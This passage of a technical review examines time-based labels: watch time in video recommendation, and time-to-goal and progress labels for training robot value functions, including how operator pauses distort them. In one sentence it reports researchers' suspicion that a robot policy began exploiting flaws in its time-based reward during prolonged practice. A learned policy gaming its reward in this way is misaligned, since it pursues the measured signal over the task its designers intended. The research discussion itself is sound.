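Here p is the probability that the person is interested, w⁺ is the average time interested people spend on videos of that length, and w⁻ is the average for uninterested people. Suppose these averages are 40 and 10 seconds for one-minute videos. An expected watch time of 25 seconds then gives p = (25 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 0.5. An expected watch time of 10 seconds gives zero, whereas dividing it by the video's length would give 0.17.

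The app has no record of who was interested, so the method estimates the two averages from the watch times. For each video length, it fits a mixture of two bell curves, then smooths the results across similar lengths. The method improved recommendations in tests on two public datasets and in a live experiment. The correction removes the time people usually take to decide, but one person's unusually long hesitation would still look like interest.

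The end of a video causes a different error. If two people finish a 30-second video, one may have had enough while the other would have watched for several minutes more. Some corrections for video length divide watch time by that length, while others, described in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), rank it against watch times for videos of similar length. In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out that such methods treat everyone who finishes a video as equally interested. In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, people who finished longer videos were more likely to like or forward them.

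The 2024 method therefore estimates how long someone would have watched if the video had not ended. For an unfinished video, this equals the recorded time. For a finished one, the recorded time is only a minimum. The method assumes that a viewer's enjoyment declines as they watch, that the burden of watching another second stays the same, and that the viewer stops when the two are equal. The method improved recommendations on three datasets and in a live experiment, but its assumption about when viewers stop fails for someone who has left the room. If the video plays to the end, the method infers that the absent viewer wanted to watch at least that much.

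Recordings of web browsing have the same weakness. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), a study of YouTube viewing, measured the time on each page as the interval until the person viewed the next one. Its researchers worried that this would overstate watch time when people left the browser idle. Ignoring pages in the background would not always help. *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior* (2014) notes that someone may have forgotten a background tab, or may be enjoying the radio station playing in it.

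### Long sessions that people regret

People can also pay full attention to something and still wish they had stopped. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to eating a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl may refill it, although the guest hoped someone would take it away.

In their model, an impulsive side and a deliberate side control a person's behavior on an app. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability q. Each item also tempts the impulsive side with probability p, in which case the person goes on to the next one whatever the deliberate side wants. While the deliberate side is interested, an item is worth v on average. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. If the person opens the app at all, the expected number of items and the expected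 net benefit are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wants, and the second covers those they see after they want to leave. With v = 2 and W = 1, two very different changes can double the length of a session.

| Content | q | p | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
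| Holds the person's interest for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

An app that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third, even if the company only wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the app can change only how tempting its content is, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. In other cases, more tempting content is also more enjoyable, so benefit and session length rise together at first and then diverge.

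These results come from a model and do not show how much of their time on real apps people regret. The model also assumes that the deliberate side's wishes are what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann say no recording can confirm a normative assumption of this kind. A switching learner might separate the two sides into two goals, but it would still need a basis for choosing which one to serve. The employee with the spreadsheet and the message probably wants help with both.

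The decision to open the app gives some further evidence, because in this model only the deliberate side makes it. That side can foresee the temptation and stay away, as Beth does when she takes the longer road to avoid the donut shop. If the app in the third row becomes any more tempting, the expected benefit of opening it falls below zero and the person stops opening it. The company would see the sessions of one of its most engaged users grow steadily longer until that user suddenly quit.

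## Value functions trained on the time left to the goal

Many robotics engineers treat the time people spend as a penalty, rather than as a sign of liking as video apps do. This gives them an easy way to train a value function.

Engineers take a recording that ends in success and subtract 1 point for every step before the end. At step t of a recording that lasts T steps, the remaining reward is −(T − t). The number of steps left, T − t, is the *time-to-goal label*. The engineers label every frame of every recording, then train a neural network to predict the label from the camera images and the instruction. Someone has to confirm that the recording ended in success, but nobody has to judge how well any part of the task went, because the labels are computed from the timestamps.

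When several recordings pass through what looks like the same state, the network can't match all their labels, so it learns roughly their average. This is the mean time the demonstrators took to reach the goal from there, including any pauses along the way. In the corridor recording, the person paused two steps from the door, and the labels at that spot average 3.5 steps. That average is a reasonable forecast of how long this person will take, but it overstates the distance to the door.

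### Advantage labels in RECAP

In *π*0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used time-to-goal labels to train robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. They call their method RECAP. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The value function is a second, smaller network.

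Each step subtracts 1 point, and a failed attempt also loses a large fixed amount, so failures get low values. Because some tasks take much longer than others, Amin and colleagues divide each task's values by the length of its longest recording, which puts them between −1 and 0. The network gives a probability for each of 201 bins in this range. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains the recorded outcome, and the value is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

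The recorded outcome is a *Monte Carlo* target, the total reward collected in the rest of the recording. The network therefore estimates the value of whatever policy produced the data. In pre-training, the data are tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, so the network learns how long people take. Later rounds add the robot's attempts, so the estimate moves toward a mixture of the two. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that other estimators can come closer to the best possible value, but they found this one simple and highly reliable.

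The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad. For each action, RECAP adds the rewards over the next 50 steps to the value of the state reached after them, then subtracts the value of the current state. The robots receive 50 commands a second, so 50 steps take about one second. In pre-training, RECAP uses the rest of the recording instead, which is noisier but requires running the value network only once per action.

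The policy's text input includes "Advantage: positive" if the resulting advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns both kinds of action, and the engineers supply the positive text when the robot is operating. They set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data counts as positive in pre-training, and usually about 40% of the robot's attempts later.

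Amin and colleagues don't apply this test to all human actions. When they fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of a single task, they mark every action as positive because this worked slightly better. They do the same for the actions of a person who takes over to correct the robot, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. But someone who takes over may stop for a second to see what has gone wrong, and the robot then learns that stopping there is a good action. The paper notes that taking over is disruptive and that even experts' corrections vary in quality.

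### Steps to go as a reward

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, turn the same kind of prediction into a reward. They first train a model both to copy demonstrations and to predict d, the number of steps to go. The robot then practices, and each action earns

r = d(now) − d(next).

An action that seems to bring success three steps closer earns 3 points, and dropping the object loses points. An attempt counts as successful when d, the estimated number of steps left, becomes very small, so the engineers don't need a separate success detector. One person can watch several robots practice at once.

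Ghasemipour and colleagues show that d is the demonstrators' own value function with the sign reversed. Writing V for −d, s for the present state, s′ for the next one and γ for the discount factor used in practice, the reward is

V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) + [γV(s′) − V(s)].

The part in square brackets has the same form as the hidden payments in the discounting example, which cancel over successive moves. The remaining part rewards the robot for being in states from which the demonstrators finish quickly. Ghasemipour and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the robot where the demonstrators are skilled. But a demonstrator who takes a phone call halfway through a task will look less skilled in every state before the call.

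Their simplest test used deliberately bad demonstrations, in which a moving point visited five other places before going to its target. A policy that copied the recordings wandered the same way. After practicing with the steps-to-go reward, it took a nearly straight path. Averaging probably helped. If the detours vary from one recording to the next, they add time almost everywhere, and places near the target still tend to have fewer steps to go. A pause that many demonstrators make in the same place would not average out.

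### What a 50-step pause does

Suppose two people record a task that needs 100 active steps. One works straight through, and the other stands still for 50 steps after step 40. At that point, the task needs 60 more steps. The first recording contains this state once, with the label 60. The second contains it 51 times, with labels from 110 down to 60, which average 85. If every frame counts equally, the network learns

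(60 + 51 × 85) / 52 = 84.5.

The pause supplies 51 of the 52 frames. Counting each person once, on arrival, would not help in this case, because the two had 60 and 110 steps left, which also average 85. It would help with more recordings. If nine people work straight through and one pauses, the average over frames is still 81, while the average over arrivals is 65.

In both of the original recordings, the state after the pause spot has 59 steps left. Leaving the pause spot therefore has an advantage of −1 − 59 + 84.5, or +24.5. It should be 0, because the person is only carrying on with the task. In every state before the pause, one person has 50 more steps to go than the other, so the estimate of the steps left is 25 too high.

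These values also affect which actions get positive labels. In pre-training, RECAP calculates the advantage at each frame by subtracting the actual time left in the recording from the predicted time left. The first 40 actions are identical in the two recordings, but their advantage is +25 in the recording without the pause and −25 in the one with it. During the pause, the actual time left falls while the prediction stays at 84.5, so the advantage rises from −25.5 to +24.5 and is above zero for the last 24 steps of standing still.

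Of the 250 actions in the two recordings, 66 have a positive advantage. A threshold that marks the top 30% as positive therefore includes those 24 steps of standing still, and the policy will learn from them as good examples. RECAP later uses a 50-step look-ahead, which gives these steps the same advantages. A stricter threshold of 10% would exclude them here, because 40 actions in the uninterrupted recording score higher.

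The pause can also change the robot's route. Under the steps-to-go reward, leaving the spot earns 84.5 − 59 = 25.5 points, while an ordinary step earns 1. The robot can't collect this repeatedly by stepping back and forth, because each step back loses 25.5 points. But suppose other people take a second route of 115 steps without pausing. The first route appears to take 125 steps, so the second looks shorter although it is actually 15 steps longer.

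Whether 125 is wrong depends on why the demonstrator paused. If the gripper was slow, a robot with the same gripper may have to wait there too, but it won't need to pause if the demonstrator stopped to take a phone call.

The estimate also depends on who recorded the demonstrations. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) includes two robot tasks, *Square*, which involves placing a nut, and *Can*, which involves putting an object in a bin. Four people each recorded 50 demonstrations of *Square*, with pause rates from 2% to 11%. The listed rates for *Can* were only 0% or 1%. A value function trained on the slowest person's *Square* demonstrations would predict a longer time to the goal from the same camera image than one trained on a faster person's.

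### Progress as a share of elapsed time

Many engineers prefer a *progress label*, which runs from 0 at the start of a recording to 1 at the end. The usual formula is t/T, the time elapsed divided by the total time. Over the next H steps, this label rises by

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T.

The position t cancels out, so every action in a recording gets the same score. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *UR-VC* to explain why such labels can't distinguish useful actions from stalls or mistakes. In their example, a robot smooths a piece of clothing, then loses its grip and wrinkles it again, but the label rises at the same rate throughout.

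Only the length of the recording affects the score. Over ten steps, progress rises by 0.10 in the uninterrupted 100-step recording and by 0.067 in the 150-step recording with the pause. If a designer marks the top 30% of actions as good, all of them will come from the uninterrupted recording. The second person's useful moves get the same score as the 50 steps of standing still.

Time-to-goal labels have the same flaw within a single recording, because they always fall by 1 per step. A value function trained on them is useful only because it can't identify which recording a frame came from, so it averages the labels of similar frames across recordings. A network that has memorized every label predicts exactly T − t, so the advantage of every action is zero. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a large value function for several passes over their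 data, and it memorized the recordings, which made its advantage labels uninformative. They switched to a smaller network, trained it for one pass and checked it on recordings it had not seen.

A progress model that does average the labels distorts the pause differently. This table shows how much each step changes the prediction when the network learns each state's average label across the two recordings.

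| Step | Fall in predicted steps left | Rise in predicted progress |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary step before the pause | 1 | 0.008 |
| Arriving at the pause spot | 1.5 | 0.108 |
| Standing still there | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the pause spot | 25.5 | 0.076 |
| An ordinary step after the pause | 1 | 0.008 |

With progress labels, even arriving at the spot appears to make as much progress as about 13 ordinary steps. The label rises from 0.27 to 0.60 while the second person stands still there, and these frames dominate the average for that state. A robot rewarded for predicted progress therefore gets a large reward for reaching a place where somebody once stopped.

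The table assumes that the network gives identical states identical predictions. Real frames differ slightly, and a network may use the differences to predict the recording's length. Zhao, Shi and colleagues warn that the network could rely on appearance, texture or movement speed. For example, if the slowest operator folded all the red shirts, the network could learn to associate red with low progress.

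The model may also continue to predict progress when a robot is making none. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, point out that robots often stall or lose ground while practicing, and that a progress model trained on successful demonstrations may not recognize this. If the model predicts rising progress during a setback, the robot earns a reward for the action that caused it. Adding recordings of stalls and setbacks to the training data doesn't solve this alone, because elapsed time also rises during a failure. Nie and colleagues instead add labels showing which of two moments in a recording is further along.

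### Why engineers use them

These labels are popular partly because a company can label thousands of hours of recordings automatically at almost no cost, whereas paying people to judge the progress in each frame would be slow and expensive. The labels also favor speed. People often move slowly when they operate a robot, and a policy that copies them will be slow too, but one trained to reduce the time left may become faster than they are.

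RECAP's results support this argument. Amin and colleagues found that policies trained on good demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts were reliable but slow, so they raised the threshold until only about 10% of the robot's attempts counted as positive. Over two rounds, each with 300 attempts shared among four robots, successful folds per hour rose by 50%. Nobody corrected the robots during these attempts. The success rate passed 90% in the first round, so most of the later gain came from speed.

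The effect was larger on harder tasks. Training on the robots' own attempts and human corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of using advantages, and RECAP was much faster. All three used time-based values, so the comparison supports RECAP's way of training the policy but doesn't test its choice of labels. None of these tests compared recordings with and without pauses, so they don't show how much the pauses hurt performance.

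Ghasemipour and colleagues also report large gains from time-based rewards. On a real robot that pushes blocks around a table, practice raised the success rate from about 62% to 87%, with only 3% more attempts at the task. In a simulated version, using 10% more robot time for practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. But practicing for too long made performance worse. The researchers suspect the policy had begun to exploit flaws in the reward, but they did not establish the cause.

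An independent test of RECAP-style labels found no benefit. Kripner and Straka trained a simulated robot arm to move a chess king between named squares. They added the robot's own attempts to demonstrations from a program that imitates the variability of a human operator. Policies trained with advantage labels did no better than policies that only copied the demonstrations. The labels had some influence, since success was 30% when the researchers asked for positive actions and 24% when they asked for negative ones.

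Kripner and Straka left out RECAP's pre-training with advantage labels and its human corrections, although they tested automatic corrections separately and found no consistent gain. The task may be another reason for the difference. In their ordinary copying experiments, the robot knocked over the king in about a third of all trials, and a label based mainly on time may give little information about how to grip a small piece precisely.

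### Policies that learn the clock

Time works as a label because demonstrations tend to proceed at a steady pace. For the same reason, a policy can learn to use time to help choose its next action, even if it isn't trained on time-based labels.

In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested this with simulated robots that had to count. In one task, the robot picks up a cube and puts it down a given number of times, then presses a button. In the other, it carries the cube back and forth between two targets. The scene looks much the same after each repetition, so the robot needs a memory. The policy they tested stores 32 frames spread evenly over the attempt, each with its time.

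When Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds, successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 on the first task and from 44 to 10 on the second. The robot usually pressed the button too early, as if it had done some of the work while standing still. It never succeeded after the pauses if it had to repeat the action more than once. Performance returned almost to normal when they kept the pauses but left them out of the robot's memory, so the interruption itself did little harm.

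They then changed the recorded times without adding any pauses. When the clock ran 1.5 times too fast, successes on the first task fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. When it ran at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. This is strong evidence that the policy was using elapsed time. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy on the first task and 80% on the second.

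A policy trained without recorded times still succeeded only 21 and 14 times with pauses, because pause frames take up space in its memory. Zhang and An also trained a policy on demonstrations with added pauses, but this made it worse at counting and did not fix the failures. A memory that skipped stretches in which nothing changed recovered at least half of the lost successes, but it relied on information that only a simulator provides.

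These results suggest that the advice to remove pauses from demonstrations has a drawback. Removing them makes time-to-goal labels more accurate, but it also makes elapsed time a better clue to progress, so a policy with memory is more likely to rely on it. The demonstrations that Zhang and An studied already contained almost no long pauses.

A two-armed robot can make a similar mistake by using one arm's progress to time the other. In *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot sort letters with each arm working independently, then paused one arm for four seconds. The other arm finished 5.12 seconds late if all the demonstrations had used the left arm first, 2.56 seconds late if both arms had always started together, and 0.25 seconds late if the training data contained many different timings.

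Most datasets lack this variety. Hu and colleagues examined 716 two-armed tasks in four public datasets and found 266 in which the timing of the arms could change without affecting the task. In 96.6% of those, every demonstration followed the same schedule. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because a policy that makes one arm wait unnecessarily for the other would fit them just as well as one that doesn't.

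Hu and colleagues created new schedules by dividing each arm's movements into segments and shifting the segments in time. They tested the letter-sorting robot from six starting points, some with one arm well ahead of the other. At the worst starting point, the robot succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 56% for the best alternative mixture of schedules.

Some waiting is necessary, however. In another task, the researchers closed a drawer just as the robot was about to put something in it. A policy trained on a single schedule tried to put the object in anyway in 98% of trials, while the policy trained on varied schedules always waited for the drawer to open again. Varying the schedule safely requires knowing which movements depend on each other. A recording in which the left arm always goes first doesn't show whether it has to, so Hu and colleagues had the AI model GPT-6 Astra write a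 program for each task that identifies these dependencies.

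## Correcting progress labels for stalls and mistakes

Timestamps alone do not show where a demonstrator stopped or undid earlier work. To correct the labels, engineers can ask people to mark the stages of a task or the moments when something went wrong, or they can compare each recording with others of the same task.

### A fixed share for each stage

Some crumpled T-shirts need only a few movements to flatten and others need many. As a result, *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that labels based on elapsed time could give a fully flattened shirt a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. In the paper's method, annotators mark the first and last frame of every stage in each video. One version has five stages: grabbing the shirt, moving it to the center of the table, flattening it, folding it and putting it in the corner.

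Each stage gets a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to the average fraction of a recording that it takes up. In the folding data the shares are 5%, 5%, 25%, 55% and 10%, so a shirt that has just been flattened always gets the label 0.35. Within a stage, the label still rises steadily with time:

label = shares of all earlier stages + share of this stage × (time since the stage began / length of the stage).

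This makes recordings agree at the stage boundaries, but a pause inside a stage still counts as progress. In the earlier example, one person does a task of 100 active steps straight through, and another pauses for 50 steps after step 40. If the first stage ends after 50 active steps, it takes up 50 of 100 steps in one recording and 100 of 150 in the other, so its share averages 0.58. The two recordings agree from the boundary onward, but the second person's label rises from 0.23 to 0.53 during the pause. The pause also raises the first stage's share from 0.50 to 0.58, so a stage where people hesitate looks like a larger part of the task.

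Chen and colleagues left out recordings with serious mistakes, so the progress labels in the remaining data never fall. To teach the model to recognize lost progress, they added short video clips played in reverse. With these clips, the model correctly classified 35 of 36 robot attempts as successful, partly successful or failed. Without them, it classified 30 correctly and tended to rate attempts too highly.

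They then used the model for weighted behavior cloning, in which some recorded actions influence the policy more than others. For each chunk of 25 actions, which lasts just under a second, let g be the predicted gain in progress. The weight is 0 if g is negative and 1 if g is above 0.01. Otherwise it is

w = (g − μ + 2σ) / 4σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains. A chunk in which nothing happens can therefore keep some weight. If σ equals μ, for example, its weight is 0.25, and the policy still learns to pause, though less strongly.

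Chen and colleagues trained four policies from the same pretrained starting point and gave each 12 trials per task.

| Training method | Successes from a flattened shirt | Successes from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all 200 hours equally | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| Copy only recordings under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 (58%) | 0 |
| Weight by ReWiND, an earlier progress model | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
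| Weight by SARM | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

ReWiND learns from elapsed time, so it is the most relevant comparison for the new labels. The two models also differ in design. With only 12 trials, chance could have affected the results, but it does not explain the gap between 8 successes and none on the harder task.

### Similar frames in other recordings

The *UR-VC* method of Zhao and colleagues needs no annotators. It relies on the fact that similar states recur in different recordings, usually at different times. For each frame, the program searches every other recording for the frame that looks most similar, using numerical descriptions from an image model. It considers only frames whose time labels are within 0.3 of the original label, and it discards any match with a similarity below 0.90, where 1 means identical. The corrected label is the average of the labels that remain:

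corrected label = (1/n) Σ (label of the best match in each recording),

where n is the number of recordings with a good enough match. Each recording contributes at most one frame to the average, so someone who stands still for 50 steps has no more influence than someone who works straight through.

This correction handles an unusual pause well. In the 150-step recording, the time labels rise from 0.27 to 0.60 during the pause. If everyone else finishes in 100 steps without stopping, their matching frames are all labeled 0.40, so the corrected label stays at 0.40 throughout the pause.

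The 0.3 limit prevents the program from properly correcting some labels in a very long pause. If the person stops for 300 steps, the labels during the pause rise from 0.10 to 0.85. Once they pass 0.70, the correct matches are more than 0.3 away, so the program has to average the labels of later states or keep the original label. But the limit also prevents a false match from moving a label by more than 0.3.

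Averaging doesn't remove a pause that every demonstrator makes. Suppose a slow gripper holds up every demonstrator for 50 steps at the same point. Frames from one demonstrator's wait are then matched to frames from the others' waits. If those frames look alike, the corrected label stays at about 0.43 during the wait and jumps by about 0.17 at the start and again at the end. An ordinary step changes the label by less than 0.01.

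Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes, in which 98% of frames had a good match. After correction, 13.4% of frames had a negative advantage, meaning that progress fell by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the recording, or about 1.7 seconds. In the earlier example of wrinkled clothing, the corrected label dropped when the robot lost its grip. But the test had no independent measure of progress, so some of the 13.4% could be false alarms.

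They also trained a policy with the corrected labels, marking the top 20% of actions as positive in the same way as RECAP. It succeeded in 142 of 180 trials, compared with 131 for a policy trained on the same recordings without advantage labels. This is weak evidence for the correction, because a difference of 11 successes could easily be chance, and eight of them came from one of the six table coverings tested. They also did not train a policy on uncorrected time labels, so the experiment cannot show that correcting them helped.

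### A dip at every retry

Robot operators often miss an object or put it down crooked, then try again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these retries to train a value model called ReTVL. Annotators mark the moment each correction begins, and the model learns to assign a lower value around that mark than in the two seconds or so before and after it.

The training compares pairs of moments. If V⁺ is the predicted value at the moment that should be better and V⁻ the value at the other, the loss is

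−w ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(V⁺ − V⁻)/0.1))].

The loss is close to zero when V⁺ is well above V⁻ and grows as the order reverses. The weight w shrinks as the better moment gets farther from the mark, because the start of a mistake and the end of a recovery are harder to pinpoint than the start of a correction. Three annotators' marks for the start of a correction differed by 0.19 seconds on average, compared with 0.51 seconds for the start of the mistake and 0.66 for the end of the recovery. Annotation took about 43 seconds per recording.

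Outside the retries, the model still learns from ordinary progress labels, which keep rising as before when a demonstrator stops to think without making a mistake. Qin and colleagues also left some mistakes unmarked, including failed corrections and cases where someone picked up the wrong object before completing the task.

They compared ReTVL with their own version of RECAP's value model on four tasks, with 30 training recordings for each.

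| Measure on new recordings | RECAP-style model | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with a higher value just before the mark than at it | 30% | 74% |
| Retries with a higher value just after the mark than at it | 85% | 97% |
| Harmful chunks of action that keep some weight in training | 74% | 21% |

ReTVL's training directly rewards a dip at the mark, so it should do well on measures of that dip. The figures for harmful actions are more informative because they show what a policy would copy.

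A reward model's values can track elapsed time almost perfectly and still fail to drop at mistakes. Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, produced values with a 0.994 rank correlation with elapsed time on clean successful recordings, the highest of the models tested. But its value was lower at the marked moment than before it in only 9% of retries.

Qin and colleagues then trained policies with SARM's weighting rule and tested each in 20 trials per task. The average success rate was 80% with ReTVL's values, 63% with the RECAP-style values and 41% with plain behavior cloning. ReTVL had the highest rate on all four tasks. On the hardest, which involved opening a drawer, the rates were 60%, 40% and 10%. The two weighted policies differed only in the value model, so this is good evidence that retry marks add useful information to time labels.

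When Qin and colleagues trained on progress labels with a dip drawn in at each mark, a seemingly simpler approach, the share of retries with a higher value before the mark fell from 74% to 49%. They suspect that the model learned the numbers in the training data without learning what a mistake looks like.

### Events that fix only the direction of change

When a robot drops a cup it was moving to a shelf, its remaining progress is hard to quantify but clearly less than before the drop. Nie and colleagues built *Event2Reward* on such comparisons. For each event, annotators mark the relevant stretch of the recording and a reference moment. The model predicts a progress value p for every frame, and training penalizes predictions that break the comparison rule for that event.

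| Event | Rule for p during the event |
|---|---|
| Stall | Within 0.02 of its value at the reference moment |
| Loss followed by recovery | At least 0.1 below its values before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress before the recording ends | No higher than at the reference moment |
| Loss without recovery | At least 0.1 below its value at the reference moment |

The penalty is the square of the amount by which a prediction breaks the rule. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 just before the cup falls and 0.62 once the robot has picked it up again. The predictions in between should be at most 0.50, which is 0.60 minus a margin of 0.1, so a prediction of 0.55 adds 0.05², or 0.0025. The margin is a training setting, not a measure of how much progress the robot lost, and it shrinks when the predictions before and after a recovered loss are close to zero.

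Time labels come only from successful recordings without marked events, so a marked stall doesn't count as progress. Nie and colleagues also shortened long motionless stretches in one source of recordings before computing the labels, and another source came with its idle frames already removed.

The ablations show that the model needs both kinds of training. Simulated robots practiced four tasks with rewards from different versions of the model. Their success rate, averaged over practice, was 36.7% with time labels and event rules, but 19.6% with time labels alone. Adding judgments about which of two whole recordings was better gave 19.4%. A control that used the same mix of recordings with the event penalties switched off gave 19.1%, so the improvement did not come from the choice of recordings.

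With event rules alone, the predictions collapsed toward zero and varied by only 0.002 within a typical recording, which left almost no reward to learn from. Most of the penalties push predictions down, and without time labels little pushes them back up. On new recordings in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, the full model satisfied only 54% of the required comparisons, against 42% with time labels alone.

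Real robots also learned faster. After 30 minutes of training on three precise insertion tasks, the average success rate was 60.0%, compared with 37.8% using Robometer's rewards and 23.3% using only a reward for success. On three easier manipulation tasks, the rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. The systems compared had different training data, so the ablations are better evidence for the event rules themselves.

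Adapting the model to a new task took ten recordings and about a minute of marking events. Building the original dataset took far more work. People inspected almost 100,000 recordings and independently annotated each of the 72,592 they kept. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also annotated them.

### Tests that include hesitation and recovery

Many tests of progress models use only successful recordings and check whether the predictions rise with time. A model can get a perfect score by estimating how long the video has been running.

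Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, introduced a harder test, Suboptimal-Value-Bench, with 800 imperfect recordings from several kinds of robot and frame-by-frame human annotations. According to Nie and colleagues, the benchmark converts the marked stretches of hesitation and retrying into reference progress curves. Wang and Li's team's own model, which builds on a system pretrained to predict how scenes change over time, scored highest overall. But an overall score can obscure how a model treats hesitation, because imperfect recordings also contain ordinary progress.

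*RoboValue* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) tests models on different abilities separately, using 2,792 recordings of 35 tasks. One test plays a successful recording forward and then backward. A model whose predictions always rise with time gets 100 for the forward half and −100 for the backward half, which average to zero. The larger version of TOPReward, which asks a vision-language model how likely it is that the task is complete, scored 93.6 on ordinary forward playback but only 25.3 on the combined test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.5 and 96.2, so not every model has this weakness.

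Another test shows models three ways a robot might continue after the same mistake: ignoring it, correcting it, or trying and failing to correct it. A model's progress predictions must fall at the mistake and then move in the expected direction at each later stage, and the model gets no credit for a recording if any direction is wrong. The best model, a version of Robo-Dopamine, scored 38.8%, while guessing each direction at random would score about 17%. Several models were better at raising their predictions when a correction began than at lowering them after it failed. A robot trained on such predictions could earn rewards for failed corrections.

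These scores do not show which way of correcting labels is best, because *RoboValue* has not yet ranked SARM, ReTVL, Event2Reward or the World Value Model. It also has no category for pauses without a mistake. Its stability score could penalize a model for handling a pause correctly, because *RoboValue* multiplies the score by the share of time during which the model's predictions change. If a demonstrator stands still for a third of a recording, a model that correctly holds its prediction steady during the pause can score at most 67, while one whose prediction keeps rising can score 100. *RoboValue* applies this score only to fluent expert recordings, so the problem should arise only during waits that the task requires.

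### Deciding when progress has stalled

Nobody can directly measure how much of a shirt-folding task is complete, so every test compares a model with someone's rule for assigning progress. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give each stage a fixed share of progress, as SARM does, but lower the label during a marked error. The label normally falls as fast as it had been rising, then climbs at a new rate to reach the correct value by the end of the stage. They call the resulting label an "annotation-based proxy" for setbacks and recovery. Their model was more accurate than SARM on a parcel-handling task, as measured by agreement with these labels.

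Different rules give different progress labels to the same behavior, for example when a robot closes its gripper on empty air and has to try again, or when its operator stops to think.

| Method | Missed grasp, then another try | Pause to think |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | Rises with time, unless annotators exclude the recording | Rises with time |
| UR-VC | Depends on similar frames in other recordings | Stays flat if other people did not pause there |
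| ReTVL | Dips, then recovers | Rises with time |
| Event2Reward | Stays flat if annotators mark a stall | Stays flat if annotators mark a stall |
| Wang, Niu and colleagues | Falls, then climbs again | Rises with time |

Nie and colleagues do not count a missed grasp as a loss, because the robot wasn't holding anything. Qin and colleagues treat it as a mistake that should lower the value. A model that follows one rule perfectly would therefore lose points on a test based on the other.

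Annotators can also disagree when they follow the same rule. In one set of 8,146 recordings, an AI model and a human annotator chose the same main category 88% of the time. Nie and colleagues sent 1,370 recordings to a third reviewer because of a disagreement or missing information. The reviewer supported the human annotation in 1,079 cases and the AI model's in 230. Both annotations needed changes in 47 cases, and 14 cases remained unresolved.

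Whether a pause for thought should count as a stall depends partly on what the label is for. Nie and colleagues define a stall as a period without observable progress, but say that waiting that the task requires is not automatically a stall. By this definition, a pause to think while folding a shirt is usually a stall, because the shirt gets no closer to being folded. This makes sense if the label describes the state of the shirt.

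Giving a pause no value makes less sense for a value function, which predicts the outcome. Chen and colleagues point out that folding goes badly if the shirt isn't flat enough, so an operator who stops to check may be improving the chance of success. A robot trained to give that pause no value may learn to fold without checking, but if the label rises throughout the pause, the robot may learn to stand still for as long as the person did.

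A pause to check the shirt also differs from the slow gripper and the phone call, because the robot must also check the shirt but may be able to do it much faster. An annotator often can't tell from video why the operator paused, but the operator could record the reason at the time. Qin and colleagues say that the start of a correction is usually easy to mark during data collection, and the same may be true of a pause.

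## Estimating the best recorded behavior instead of the average

If one operator paused in a state that another got through without stopping, the reason for the pause may not matter, because the second recording shows that the task can be done without it. A learner can therefore base its estimates on the better recordings instead of averaging over all of them. Its value function then predicts how long the task would take from a given state for someone who always did about as well as the best demonstrators, rather than how long it would take the demonstrators on average.

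### Giving good outcomes more weight

In the earlier example of a 50-step pause, the return from the point of the pause is −60 for the person who works straight through and −110 for the one who stops, an average of −85. The simplest optimistic estimate is the maximum, −60, but *GAS* (2026), which presents a method for learning from recordings under safety limits, warns that a plain maximum over the data can be inflated by rare lucky samples.

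*Expectile regression* is a compromise between the average and the maximum. If V is the estimate and G is the return in a recording, the learner minimizes the average of

w (G − V)², where w = τ if G is above V, and 1 − τ if G is below it.

At τ = 0.5 both kinds of error count equally, and the result is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9, underestimating a good return counts nine times as much as overestimating a bad one by the same amount. For the two recordings, setting the derivative to zero gives

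0.9 (−60 − V) = 0.1 (V + 110), so V = −65.

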